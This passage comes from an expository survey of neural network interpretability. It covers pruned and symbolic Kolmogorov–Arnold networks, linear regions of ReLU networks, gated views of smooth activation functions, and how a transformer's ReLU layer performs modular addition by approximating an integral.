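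The network has no way to drop a layer, so Bagrow and Bongard tried two additions that provide one. The first, forward connections, carries the inputs and the results of every earlier layer directly to each later layer, so gates can close the path through the layers in between. The second, exits, gives every layer its own connections to the output. All the exits contribute at first, but training gradually settles on one, which removes the layers after it. For $\sin(x + y^2)$, exiting after the first hidden layer gives exactly the depth of the formula. Combined with gates, either addition allowed training to determine both the network's depth and its number of curves.

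### The Nguyen problems

The Nguyen problems are a standard set of formulas for testing whether a method can recover an expression from data. Bagrow and Bongard used the first ten, eight of which have one variable. For those eight, their network started with 60 curves in four layers. The table gives the median error over ten random starts and, in brackets, the median number of curves that still contributed to the output. The gated networks in the table use the highest penalty per open gate, $\beta = 0.1$.

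| Formula | Standard KAN | Gates only | Gates and exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^3 + x^2 + x$ | 0.0011 (60) | 0.0055 (10) | below 0.0001 (1) |
| $x^6 + x^5 + x^4 + x^3 + x^2 + x$ | 0.0029 (60) | 0.0169 (13) | 0.0003 (1) |
| $\sin x + \sin(x + x^2)$ | 0.0007 (60) | 0.0093 (8) | 0.0001 (1) |

Gates alone made the networks smaller but less accurate than the standard KAN on all ten problems. With a way to choose the depth, the networks were generally both smaller and more accurate. One exception was $\sqrt{x}$, which networks with exits but no gates also reduced to a single curve, but with an error of 0.0027, against 0.0006 for the standard KAN. This is probably because a cubic spline cannot match the square root's infinite slope at zero.

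The one-variable problems are a weak test of formula recovery, though, because a single learned curve with input $x$ and output $y$ is just a plot of the target. The curve for $\sin x + \sin(x + x^2)$ is accurate, but it contains no separate sines, and nothing else in the network reveals the expression. These results show that training can discard layers it doesn't need. Testing whether the remaining curves match the parts of a formula requires problems with two or more variables.

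Gates and exits also shrank networks trained on measured data. A standard KAN predicted the strength of concrete samples with an error of 4.91 megapascals (MPa) using 351 curves. A version with gates, exits and forward connections reached 4.87 MPa with 64 curves. For a simulated ecosystem of three species, networks with gates were smaller but less accurate, sometimes much less.

### Formulas and splines in competition

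Fewer curves are easier to survey, but someone still has to recognise the function each spline represents. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, therefore build the library of functions into the network. Every curve is a sum of candidate terms, each with its own gate: library functions such as $x$, $x^2$, $\sqrt{x}$ and $\log(x+1)$, sine and cosine waves of a few fixed frequencies, and the usual spline with its SiLU. Training adjusts the size of each term and determines which terms are kept. If no combination of named functions fits, the spline can remain.

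The competition is not even. A library function or a wave has one coefficient and costs one unit in the training objective, while the spline has 15 numbers and costs 15. The objective is

$$\tfrac12 \ln(\text{mean squared error}) + \beta\,\frac{k \ln n}{2n},$$

where $k$ is the expected total cost of the open terms and $n$ is the number of data points. With $\beta = 1$ and 800 points, a library function earns its place if it lowers the squared error by about 0.8 per cent. A spline has to lower it by about 12 per cent. Spline gates also start with a lower chance of being open.

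For the first 500 passes through the data, there was no penalty on the terms, and the spline gates opened further. Once the penalty was introduced, the spline gates closed faster than the others. The table shows results for four real datasets: aircraft wing section noise, concrete strength, power plant output and the temperature at which materials become superconducting. The counts are medians over 30 training runs, and $R^2$ is the share of variance explained on unseen data.

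| Dataset | Curves at the start | Still active | Without a spline | Library functions only | $R^2$ | $R^2$ of standard KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing noise | 30 | 26 | 23 | 6 | 0.912 | 0.911 |
| Concrete | 448 | 61 | 61 | 25 | 0.894 | 0.915 |
| Power plant | 25 | 16 | 16 | 6 | 0.937 | 0.932 |
| Superconductors | 30 | 16 | 14 | 6 | 0.682 | 0.696 |

Between a quarter and two fifths of the active curves ended up purely symbolic, meaning they contain only library functions. Most of the others no longer had a spline but kept some sine and cosine terms. These curves also have exact formulas, but a sum of sines and cosines is often just another flexible way to draw a curve, and doesn't necessarily mean that anything in the data is periodic.

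For the concrete model, Bagrow and Bongard traced how one network predicts that a particular mix will harden with age. The branch that contributes most takes the logarithm of the age and applies a function made of a straight line plus two sine waves. Over the first year its output rises more and more slowly, as it should, and it accounts for 14.2 of the 24.7 MPa that the network adds between day 3 and day 365. But the sine waves only happen to bend the right way over the ages in the data. They don't reflect how concrete hardens, and nothing keeps them from turning downwards at later ages.

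The predictions did become more plausible. Concrete normally gains strength as it cures, but the standard KAN predicted that strength would fall by more than 1 MPa with age for 63.5 per cent of the mixes. The competing-terms version predicted such a fall for 8.8 per cent, though its overall error was slightly higher. The two networks also differed in their training objectives and penalties, so the library may not explain all of the improvement.

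### Readable curves and correct functions

A good fit does not show what a KAN's curves mean, as the standard KAN on $\sin(x + y^2)$ illustrates. To measure the problem, Bagrow and Bongard define symbolic fidelity as the share of a network's active curves that a short formula can reproduce. The formula may be a sum of up to $J$ functions from a list, each shifted and scaled, and its error relative to the curve's standard deviation must stay within a tolerance $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula has to explain at least 99 per cent of the curve's variance.

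The results depend heavily on these two settings. On the concrete data with $\epsilon = 0.1$, one function from the list was enough for 82 per cent of the curves in the competing-terms network and 26 per cent in the standard KAN. With three functions allowed, the figures rose to 94 and 83 per cent. Bagrow and Bongard acknowledge that the competing-terms network has an advantage, because the list overlaps with the functions it had available in training.

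A network can score highly and still compute the wrong function. For the Nguyen formula $\sin(x^2)\cos x - 1$, each curve in one set of competing-terms networks could be reproduced to within 1 per cent by two functions, but the networks explained only 80 per cent of the variance in the target. Standard KANs of the same shape explained practically all of it, although only 12.5 per cent of their curves met that criterion. In the smallest networks for the three-species ecosystem, nearly all the curves could be reproduced by a few functions, and the networks predicted the next moment with little error. But the real system is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between two starting points grow over time, and in the median network this growth had almost disappeared.

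Even a perfect fit doesn't determine which curves are right, as the two ways of representing a product showed earlier. Bagrow and Bongard tested which alternative training produces by fitting $\sin(x)/x$ with a network that multiplies the outputs of just two curves. The natural answer is $\sin x$ and $1/x$, but infinitely many other pairs have the same product, such as $e^{x/10}\sin x$ and $e^{-x/10}/x$. The standard KAN learned an accurate pair that resembled no familiar function. The competing-terms version learned $\sin x$ and $1/x$.

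Both of these were already among its candidate terms, so this tested choosing the answer more than discovering it. A harder test removed $1/x$ from the library. In three of five runs, the spline then learned $1/x$ almost exactly, which the splines of a standard KAN never did. A partial library can evidently determine a curve it doesn't contain, because once one curve has settled on $\sin x$, the other has to be $1/x$.

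The library of functions and the penalty on each term still determine which of several equivalent sets of curves is chosen, because they all fit the data equally well. Preferring short formulas is reasonable in physics, where short formulas have often been right. For a network that predicts text, it is much less clear which functions belong in the library.

### Irregular curves

The old objection that the theorem's inner functions are too rough to learn applies to KANs as well. Liu and colleagues accept it for the two-layer form in the theorem. They reply that a KAN may have more layers, and that the functions people meet in science are usually smooth and built up from simpler parts. Their example is

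$$\exp\big(\sin(x_1^2 + x_2^2) + \sin(x_3^2 + x_4^2)\big).$$

Three layers of smooth curves represent the function exactly: squares, then sines, then an exponential. Two layers of smooth curves may not be able to. *Singularity Formation* (Wang, 2026), a thesis by one of the inventors of KANs, reports an experiment on a close variant of this function. A two-layer KAN learned wildly oscillating curves, while a three-layer KAN learned smooth curves, had a lower error, and lost less accuracy between the training data and new data.

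The reply works for functions of this kind, but the theorem no longer applies, and Liu and colleagues know of no version of it for deeper networks. Deep KANs can still approximate any continuous function because they include ordinary SiLU networks as a special case, but networks with fixed activation functions already had that guarantee. The favorable error rate also holds only if a smooth representation exists, and for most practical tasks nobody knows whether one does or how many layers it would need.

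### Accuracy, size and scale

Liu and colleagues report that small KANs match or beat larger ordinary networks at fitting functions, and that their error falls faster as the number of parameters grows. Wang shows the same pattern on five toy functions, where the KANs' error fell almost as the inverse fourth power of their size while ordinary networks soon stopped improving. These comparisons come from the people who invented KANs, and the test functions suit the design because they are compositions of smooth one-variable functions, as KANs are. A ReLU network has to approximate every sine with straight pieces. The results are good evidence for problems with that structure but provide little evidence about images or text.

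A fair comparison also depends on what counts as equal size. A KAN with ten grid intervals has about 15 times as many parameters as an ordinary network of the same width and depth, so an ordinary network with as many parameters as the KAN can be almost four times as wide. Bagrow and Bongard's experiments compare KANs with other KANs, so they don't show how KANs compare with ordinary networks.

The evidence that people can read KANs comes from small problems with named inputs, five in the bond formula and 13 in the concrete model. Barez and colleagues class KANs with the methods that make a network interpretable by design, but an MLP layer in a language model is much larger than these examples. A layer that expands 1,000 numbers to 4,000 and maps them back has 8 million connections. As a KAN, it would have 8 million curves and 120 million parameters, and its inputs would be unnamed activations.

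Closing most of the connections would help, but the remaining curves would still feed into one another. Bagrow and Bongard point out that the number of paths through a network can grow very quickly with its depth, and that even a network of only simple curves may produce an unwieldy expression. Their explanation of how concrete hardens covers the four most influential branches of a network that started with 32, for one mix and one input.

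## ReLU neurons as switches between linear functions

We can make activation functions visible by building a different kind of network, one with learned curves. We can also do it by rewriting an ordinary ReLU network after training, without changing what it computes. Once we know which neurons are on for a given input, the network reduces to a single affine function.

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) records the state of a ReLU layer in a diagonal matrix $D$, with a 1 on the diagonal for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. Multiplying the layer's pre-activations by $D$ keeps those of the neurons that are on and sets the others to zero, exactly as ReLU does. A network with two hidden layers then computes

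$$h_1 = D_1(W_1x + b_1), \qquad h_2 = D_2(W_2h_1 + b_2), \qquad f(x) = W_3h_2 + b_3.$$

Substituting the first expression into the second, and the second into the third, gives

$$f(x) = W_3D_2W_2D_1W_1\,x + \big(W_3D_2W_2D_1b_1 + W_3D_2b_2 + b_3\big).$$

The product in front of $x$ is one matrix, and the bracket is one constant vector. $D_1$ and $D_2$ depend on $x$ only through its activation pattern, the list of which neurons are on and which are off. All inputs with the same pattern therefore have the same affine function, and they form a linear region.

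Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

It has four activation patterns.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Region | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $x_1 > x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ | $-x_1 - 3x_2 + 2$ |
| on | off | $x_1 > x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
| off | on | $x_1 \le x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ | $-2x_1 - 2x_2 + 2$ |
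| off | off | $x_1 \le x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ | $0$ |

At the point (1, 0.5), both pre-activations are 0.5, so both neurons are on. The formula in the top row gives −1 − 1.5 + 2 = −0.5, and the original expression gives 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5 as well.

The boundaries between regions show what each neuron contributes. If neuron 1 is on and the input crosses the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, neuron 2 switches on, and the slopes of $f$ change from (1, −1) to (−1, −3). The difference of (−2, −2) is neuron 2's outgoing weight of −2 times its incoming weights of (1, 1). The output doesn't jump, because neuron 2's activation is still zero on the line. Each ReLU neuron in the first hidden layer puts one straight crease into the function. Creases from later layers bend where they cross earlier ones, because the affine function that feeds the later neuron changes there.

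### An exact explanation for each input

In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) used this algebra to develop a method for explaining classifiers. They proved that each linear region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, though it may extend to infinity. With the pattern fixed, every neuron's pre-activation is an affine function of the input. Requiring a neuron to be on or off therefore gives a linear inequality, and the region is the set of inputs that satisfy all of these inequalities.

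The OpenBox method goes through the training examples one at a time, finds the activation pattern of each, and computes the affine function for each new pattern. The coefficients of that function explain the prediction, and the inequalities that define the region explain why the input falls into it. For images there is one coefficient per pixel and class, so each class's coefficients can be displayed as an image.

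Chu and colleagues tested small ReLU networks on points in a plane and on two pairs of clothing types from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures. They also trained versions whose weights had to be sparse and non-negative.

| Data | Hidden neurons | Possible patterns | Patterns found | Patterns found with constrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | 22 | 4,194,304 | 266 | 41 |
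| Ankle boots and bags | 10 | 1,024 | 78 | 3 |
| Coats and pullovers | 10 | 1,024 | 23 | 18 |

The networks used far fewer patterns than they could have, because the states of later neurons depend strongly on those of earlier ones. The constraints reduced the number further with almost no loss of accuracy. On coats and pullovers, the unconstrained network classified 86.8 per cent of the test images correctly and the constrained one 86.7 per cent. The constrained network's coefficients were also easier to recognise, with the collar and breast of the coats and the shoulders of the pullovers standing out. Logistic regression, which is linear, reached 83.9 per cent, so the ReLUs added about three percentage points here, but only 0.2 on boots and bags.

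The team compared OpenBox with LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of an input. On 600 test images from each pair, the predictions of LIME's model often differed from the network's, especially for coats and pullovers, while OpenBox's matched every time. OpenBox gave about half of the images exactly the same explanation as their nearest neighbours, because each image and its neighbour lay in the same region.

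Perfect agreement follows from the algebra, though, so it is not evidence that the explanations are useful. The coefficients are the gradients of the class scores (before the final conversion to probabilities), which a saliency map already displays. OpenBox adds the region in which they hold. For the network that computes $\lvert x \rvert$, it would give a slope of 1 for positive $x$ and −1 for negative $x$, which describes the function completely. For boots and bags, the same kind of description has 78 regions with 784 coefficients each, or over 61,000 numbers per class. Chu and colleagues displayed the coefficients for the region that contained the most images.

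### Regions as the unit of analysis

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed describing what networks have learned in terms of linear regions, or groups of neighbouring regions. They thought single neurons were unsuitable because so many are polysemantic. The usual alternative is to look for directions, meaning fixed combinations of neurons, but this ignores the network's nonlinearity. In a linear network, scaling up a layer's activations should leave the predicted class unchanged. When they scaled up a layer's activations in an image classifier processing a picture of a cougar, the prediction changed to a cheetah.

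Two regions that share a boundary differ in the state of a single neuron, so their affine functions are usually similar. Black and colleagues therefore expected each feature of the data to correspond to a cluster of nearby regions. They measured the distance between two regions as the number of neurons whose states differ. They tested the idea on the image classifier InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2 small.

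Clusters of similar activation patterns mostly had a single meaning, such as synonyms for groups of patients in medical trials. This is mildly surprising, since the patterns record only which neurons are on, not how strongly they respond. However, a standard factorisation method found directions in the same activations that also largely had a single meaning, across all the regions of the layer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that regions are the better unit. Also, GPT-2 uses GELU, so its MLP layers have no exact linear regions.

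One study of InceptionV1 counted how many neurons switched on or off per unit of distance between the activations for two images. This number was higher for images of different classes than for images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew towards the output, and was absent in an untrained network. Training evidently places some of the boundaries between linear regions where they help to separate classes.

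Black and colleagues had less success with a prediction about scaling activation vectors. They expected the predicted class to change where a vector crosses many boundaries. As they shrank a vector, it did cross a dense band of boundaries about halfway to zero. As they enlarged it, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the predicted class still changed. They were not sure whether the approach was worth the effort, because it had not yet given them features that one can understand separately.

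### The number of regions

The drawback is easiest to see in a network small enough to examine completely. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters on sequences of three kinds of brackets. At each position, the model has to output the current symbol, the number of brackets still open, and whether the sequence has been valid so far. Each of its two MLP layers has 256 ReLU neurons.

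Over 220,738 samples, McCann found 67,313 different activation patterns in the first MLP layer, an average of 3.3 samples per pattern, and 145,834 in the second, an average of 1.5. At least 70,930 of the second layer's patterns, nearly half, must have occurred only once. A list of affine functions, one per pattern, would be almost as long as a list of the samples. A solution McCann wrote by hand used 15 neurons, but his description of the trained model had to keep all 256 in each layer.

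In *Investigating the Compositional Structure Of Deep Neural Networks*, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2020) grouped images of handwritten digits by their pattern of active neurons in a classifier's last hidden layer. If a group contained more than one predicted label, they split it by the patterns in the layer before, and continued backwards in the same way. In networks with five hidden layers, the average group had only three to five images, although the largest had up to 2,000. Misclassified images were mostly alone in their group. An input's pattern can therefore help identify unusual cases, even when there are too many patterns to examine one by one.

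Larger models are likely to be worse. *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (2023) argues that the number of regions an MLP layer can use grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension of the attention output that feeds it. The intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways that output can vary.

Individual regions are simple. A region could have as many faces as the network has neurons, but *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that most have far fewer, both before and after training. The paper also proves an upper bound on the average number of faces that explains why adding layers doesn't make regions more complicated. A short list of inequalities may therefore be enough to describe one region, but the number of regions stays the same.

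*REALM* (2026) reduces the number of linear regions by merging them. It collects activation patterns into a few groups on which the network is approximately affine and fits a simple model to each. The result is short enough to read, but it loses the exactness that made linear regions attractive.

### Counting regions does not measure nonlinearity

A network with many regions is not necessarily highly nonlinear. For example, the two-neuron networks for $\lvert x \rvert$ and $x$ both have the regions $x > 0$ and $x < 0$, but the graph of the second is a straight line.

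Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, tested how well the number of regions predicts nonlinearity in practice. They moved in a straight line from one input, $x_0$, to another, $x_1$, and located every boundary on the way, apart from extremely small regions. They then compared the network's output with a straight line between its outputs at the two ends. For a single output $f$, their measure, absolute deviation, is

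$$\lVert x_1 - x_0 \rVert \int_0^1 \Big| f\big(x_0 + t(x_1 - x_0)\big) - (1-t)f(x_0) - t f(x_1) \Big|\,dt.$$

The path from −1 to 1 crosses one boundary in both the network that computes $\lvert x \rvert$ and the one that computes $x$, but the deviation is 1 for $\lvert x \rvert$ and 0 for $x$. For the nearly straight function $0.95x + 0.05\lvert x \rvert$, the deviation is 0.05.

The team trained two kinds of image classifier, VGG8 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In some runs they randomly changed some of the training labels. A network that memorises wrong labels has to treat similar images differently, so it should end up more nonlinear. The team measured both quantities along 1,024 closed paths, each passing through slightly shifted copies of one training image.

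As expected, absolute deviation was higher than with clean labels on 99 to 100 per cent of the paths, at every level of label noise and in both kinds of network. The number of regions rose on 78 to 100 per cent of the paths in ResNet18 but fell on practically all of them in VGG8. Across all the training conditions, including those on CIFAR-100, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, where 1 would mean that they ranked the paths identically.

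The measures also diverged as networks grew. Gamba and colleagues trained ResNet18s of increasing width with 20 per cent of the labels noisy. The number of regions kept rising with width, but absolute deviation rose only until the network was just large enough to fit all the training labels, then fell along with the error on new images. Beyond that width, neighbouring regions became more alike as their number grew.

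Absolute deviation is also imperfect, because it covers only the chosen paths and did not separate some of the noise levels, such as 40 and 60 per cent in VGG8. Even so, the evidence is strong enough to change how one should read McCann's figures, since the 145,834 patterns might correspond to thousands of clearly different functions or to slight variations on a few. The experiments described later test this more directly by replacing a whole layer with one linear map.

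### Smooth activation functions as soft switches

*Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating* (Sabih, Hannig and Teich, 2026) extends the idea of a switch to smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU. Part of the motivation is that a single adjustable circuit could then implement all activation functions on analogue chips.

Their building block, threshold gating, mixes a small number of affine functions, which they call branches. With two branches it is

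$$g(x)\,(s_1x + c_1) + \big(1 - g(x)\big)(s_2x + c_2), \qquad g(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\tau(x - \theta)}}.$$

The gate $g$ rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold $\theta$, and $\tau$ controls how sharply. (Here $x$ is the number that enters the activation function.) With $\theta = 0$ and $s(x)$ for the sigmoid, as before, three common functions have exact forms:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{ReLU}(x) &= \mathbf{1}[x > 0]\cdot x + \mathbf{1}[x \le 0]\cdot 0 && (\tau \to \infty)\\
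\mathrm{SiLU}(x) &= s(x)\cdot x + \big(1 - s(x)\big)\cdot 0 && (\tau = 1)\\
\tanh(x) &= s(2x)\cdot 1 + \big(1 - s(2x)\big)\cdot(-1) && (\tau = 2)
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. ReLU and SiLU have the same branches, $x$ and 0, and differ only in how abruptly they switch between them. At $x = 2$, the SiLU gate is 0.88, so the output is 88 per cent of the first branch, or 1.76. The branches of tanh are constants, so the input determines only their mixture.

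GELU does not fit exactly, because its gate is the normal probability $\Phi(x)$ and not a sigmoid. Sabih and colleagues approximate it with $x\,s(1.702x)$ and report an error of less than 0.3 per cent for each element, but that figure is too low. At $x = 2$, GELU is 1.9545 and the approximation is 1.9357, a difference of about 0.019, or 1 per cent. At $x = -2$ the difference is the same size, but GELU is only −0.0455, so the relative error is about 41 per cent.

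They also offer a theorem to explain why two branches are enough for most activation functions in use. It guarantees only that the two branches match the function's value at the threshold and the slopes it approaches far to the left and far to the right, not necessarily the curve in between. For tanh, both slopes are zero, and the construction in the proof gives a function that is zero everywhere. The exact form of tanh above comes from choosing the constants separately.

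### Conversion of pretrained networks

Sabih and colleagues replaced the activation functions in pretrained networks with their gated forms without changing any weights. The table gives the image classifiers' percentage accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and the language models' perplexity on the WikiText-2 dataset. The three ViT-B/16 rows have different baselines because they use different test sets.

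| Network | Activation function | Measure | Original | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | accuracy | 80.35 | 80.35 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | SiLU, sigmoid | accuracy | 77.67 | 77.67 |
| ViT-B/16 | GELU | accuracy | 81.10 | 80.01 |
| ViT-B/16, $\tau$ fitted for each layer | GELU | accuracy | 80.86 | 80.46 |
| ViT-B/16, three fitted branches | GELU | accuracy | 85.14 | 85.14 |
| SmolLM-135M | SiLU | perplexity | 20.295 | 20.295 |
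| TinyLlama-1.1B | SiLU | perplexity | 10.160 | 10.160 |
| GPT-2 (124M) | GELU | perplexity | 29.249 | 29.314 |

Where the gated form is exact, nothing changed, as the algebra requires, which confirms that the software works. The GELU results are more informative because small errors in every neuron can add up. ViT-B/16 lost more than one percentage point of accuracy with the standard approximation. GPT-2's perplexity rose by 0.22 per cent on WikiText-2 and by 0.85 per cent on OpenWebText. With three branches and nine fitted numbers per layer, ViT-B/16 no longer lost accuracy, although this was tested only on a subset of 5,000 images.

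A version of the ReLU algebra also works for smooth networks with soft gates. If we fix every gate at its value for one particular input, we can multiply the layers together. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) does something similar for whole language models by treating selected nonlinear factors as constants. The resulting matrices reproduced the output vectors of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 with a relative error of around one part in a million.

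Such a matrix holds for a single input, whereas a ReLU network's affine function holds throughout a region. Even for a small change in the input, the matrix can give the wrong change in output. For example, a SiLU neuron with a pre-activation of 2 has a gate of 0.88. If the gate is held fixed, raising the pre-activation by 0.1 adds 0.088 to the output, but the true increase is about 0.109 because the gate also increases slightly. Many matrices turn one given nonzero vector into another, but this one is of interest because it comes from the network's own weights.

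### What the gates leave unexplained

Sabih and colleagues argue that gates make activation functions easier to interpret because each branch has a defined role. This is true of a single unit. But $\tau = 1$ and $\theta = 0$ hold for every SiLU neuron, even in a network with random weights, so these values cannot reflect anything a particular network has learned. The networks for $\lvert x \rvert$ and $x$ compute different functions with the same gates and branches. Sabih and colleagues also note that enough branches can approximate any continuous function, so the fact that an activation function has a gated form reveals little about it.

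The gate parameters can be more informative when they are learned. Sabih and colleagues trained a speech recogniser built from LSTMs, which process a sequence step by step and use sigmoids to control how much of their memory to keep. With 128 units per layer, letting each unit learn its own $\tau$ and $\theta$ lowered the word error rate from 19.53 to 15.01 per cent. When they also allowed the branches to carry the input, as in SiLU, the rate was 16.82 per cent. With 512 units, the three rates were 11.77, 10.35 and 12.42 per cent, in the same order. Constant branches therefore seem to suit memory control, perhaps because the share of memory kept has to stay between 0 and 1. The evidence is thin, with one random seed and 130 test recordings, but it concerns what an activation function is good for. Rewriting the functions could not have provided this evidence without training and comparing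 the alternatives. Sabih and colleagues suggest that the distribution of learned gate parameters across layers could help to explain a model, but they leave that for future work.

Activation patterns, unlike the fixed gates, depend on what the network has learned, since the weights determine where each neuron switches. But we can't tell from the patterns why a neuron should switch there. In the worked example, the second neuron turns on when $x_1 + x_2$ passes 1 and subtracts twice the excess. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were doses of two drugs and 1 were the largest safe total, the reason would be obvious, but we would need another source to tell us what the inputs and the threshold represent.

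## A ReLU layer that adds numbers by approximating an integral

For one small network, we can explain why each ReLU neuron switches where it does, because the task is simple and we know what the inputs mean. The network does modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Modulo 59, for example, 30 + 40 is 11, because 70 − 59 = 11. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on this task, and *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* explains how its 512 ReLU neurons work together. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to a sum that approximates an integral, and the integral gives the score for a possible answer.

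### What earlier work left out

Modular addition became a standard test case because of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples early and learns to answer new ones only much later, often suddenly. In 2023 Nanda, Chan and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer that had grokked. It represented the two numbers, $a$ and $b$, by sines and cosines, and its score for each possible answer $c$ followed $\cos(k(a+b-c))$ for a few values of $k$. This cosine is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. Their analysis described the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the ReLUs compute the outputs from the inputs.

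In the same year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues found a second algorithm in transformers with constant attention. They called it the pizza algorithm, and the earlier one the clock. They worked out what the MLP layer does by running it on every possible input, which amounts to listing a function's values in a table. Gromov, also in 2023, wrote down a formula for a network with the activation function $x^2$. Yip and colleagues think he gave too little evidence that trained networks follow it.

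The transformer that Yip and colleagues studied uses the pizza algorithm. Its attention gives both numbers the same constant weight, so everything before the MLP layer is linear and averages the two. They trained it on 80 per cent of the 3,481 possible pairs, and it learned to answer all of them correctly.

### Why the layer must double an angle

Arrange the numbers 0 to 58 evenly around a circle, with $a$ at the angle $ka$, where $k = 2\pi/59$. The network represents each number by the coordinates of its point, $(\cos ka, \sin ka)$. Averaging gives the midpoint between the points for $a$ and $b$, whose first coordinate is

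$$\tfrac12(\cos ka + \cos kb) = \cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a-b)\big)\,\cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)\big).$$

The second coordinate is the same, except that its last factor is a sine. The midpoint therefore lies in the direction $k(a+b)/2$, or in the opposite direction if the first factor is negative.

This direction doesn't determine the answer. Modulo 59, 5 + 6 and 30 + 40 are both 11, but the midpoint of the first pair points towards 5.5 on the circle and the midpoint of the second towards 35, on the opposite side. Doubling the angle removes the difference, because 11 and 70 are the same point. In terms of waves, the MLP layer receives the cosine and sine of $k(a+b)/2$ and has to produce those of $k(a+b)$, which have twice the frequency. The last matrix compares the result with the angle $kc$ of each possible answer, and the score is

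$$\big\lvert\cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a-b)\big)\big\rvert\,\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

On a single circle, the wrong answers next to the right one would score 99.4 per cent as high as the right one. Combining several circles widens the gap. The trained network uses four, with frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Multiplying each frequency by $2\pi/59$ gives its $k$. On the first circle, consecutive numbers are 12 places apart.

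### The pattern in the weights

Yip and colleagues wrote the network's weights as waves and found a simple pattern. Up to scale, neuron $i$ has the pre-activation

$$\cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a-b)\big)\,\cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi_i\big)$$

and the outgoing weight $\cos(kc + 2\phi_i)$ to answer $c$. Each neuron has its own phase $\phi_i$, which shifts its wave sideways, and the outgoing weight contains twice that phase.

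In most neurons, a single frequency explains more than 96 per cent of the variance of the pre-activation and more than 98 per cent of the variance of the outgoing weights. Among the neurons with frequency 12, a linear fit between the incoming and outgoing phases has an $R^2$ above 0.99. The incoming phases cover the whole circle with an average gap of 0.054 radians, but they are not evenly spaced. The standard deviation of the gaps is 0.049 radians, only slightly less than random placement would give.

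### One rectangle per neuron

One can estimate the area under a curve by filling it with narrow rectangles and adding up their areas. The combined output of all neurons with the same frequency has this form. A neuron's phase gives the position of its rectangle, the activation times the outgoing weight gives the height, and the overall size of the neuron's weights gives the width. As the number of neurons grows, the sum approaches an integral with a known value:

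$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\big)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The formula leaves out the factor $\cos(k(a-b)/2)$, which is the same for all these neurons. If that factor is negative, the other half of the neurons turns on, but the integral does not change.

We can see how the sum works with just twelve neurons. Suppose their phases are 30 degrees apart, $a$ and $b$ are both 0, and we want the score for the correct answer, 0.

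| Phase | Activation | Outgoing weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30° and −30° | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.43 each |
| 60° and −60° | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 each |
| All others | 0 | varies | 0 |

The products add up to 1.37. Each rectangle is $2\pi/12 = 0.52$ wide, so the total area is about 0.72, while the exact integral is 0.67. For an answer half a turn away on the circle, all the outgoing weights change sign, so the total is −0.72. The trained network has 128 neurons per frequency on average, so its rectangles are much narrower.

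The activation patterns of this ReLU network have a geometric meaning. For any pair of numbers $a$ and $b$, the active neurons are those whose phases lie in one half of the circle, and that half rotates as $a + b$ increases.

### The part of ReLU that does the work

A Fourier series, which writes a repeating curve as a sum of waves, shows where the doubled frequency comes from:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos t) = \frac1\pi + \frac12\cos t + \frac{2}{3\pi}\cos 2t - \frac{2}{15\pi}\cos 4t + \dots$$

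Let $t = k(a+b)/2 + \phi$. As $\phi$ goes once around the circle, the outgoing weight $\cos(kc+2\phi)$ completes two cycles. The product of two waves with different numbers of cycles averages to zero over the full circle, so only the second harmonic, $\cos 2t$, contributes to the integral. Its contribution is $\frac{2}{3\pi}\times\pi = \frac23$ times the cosine of the phase difference between the two waves, or $\frac23\cos(k(a+b-c))$.

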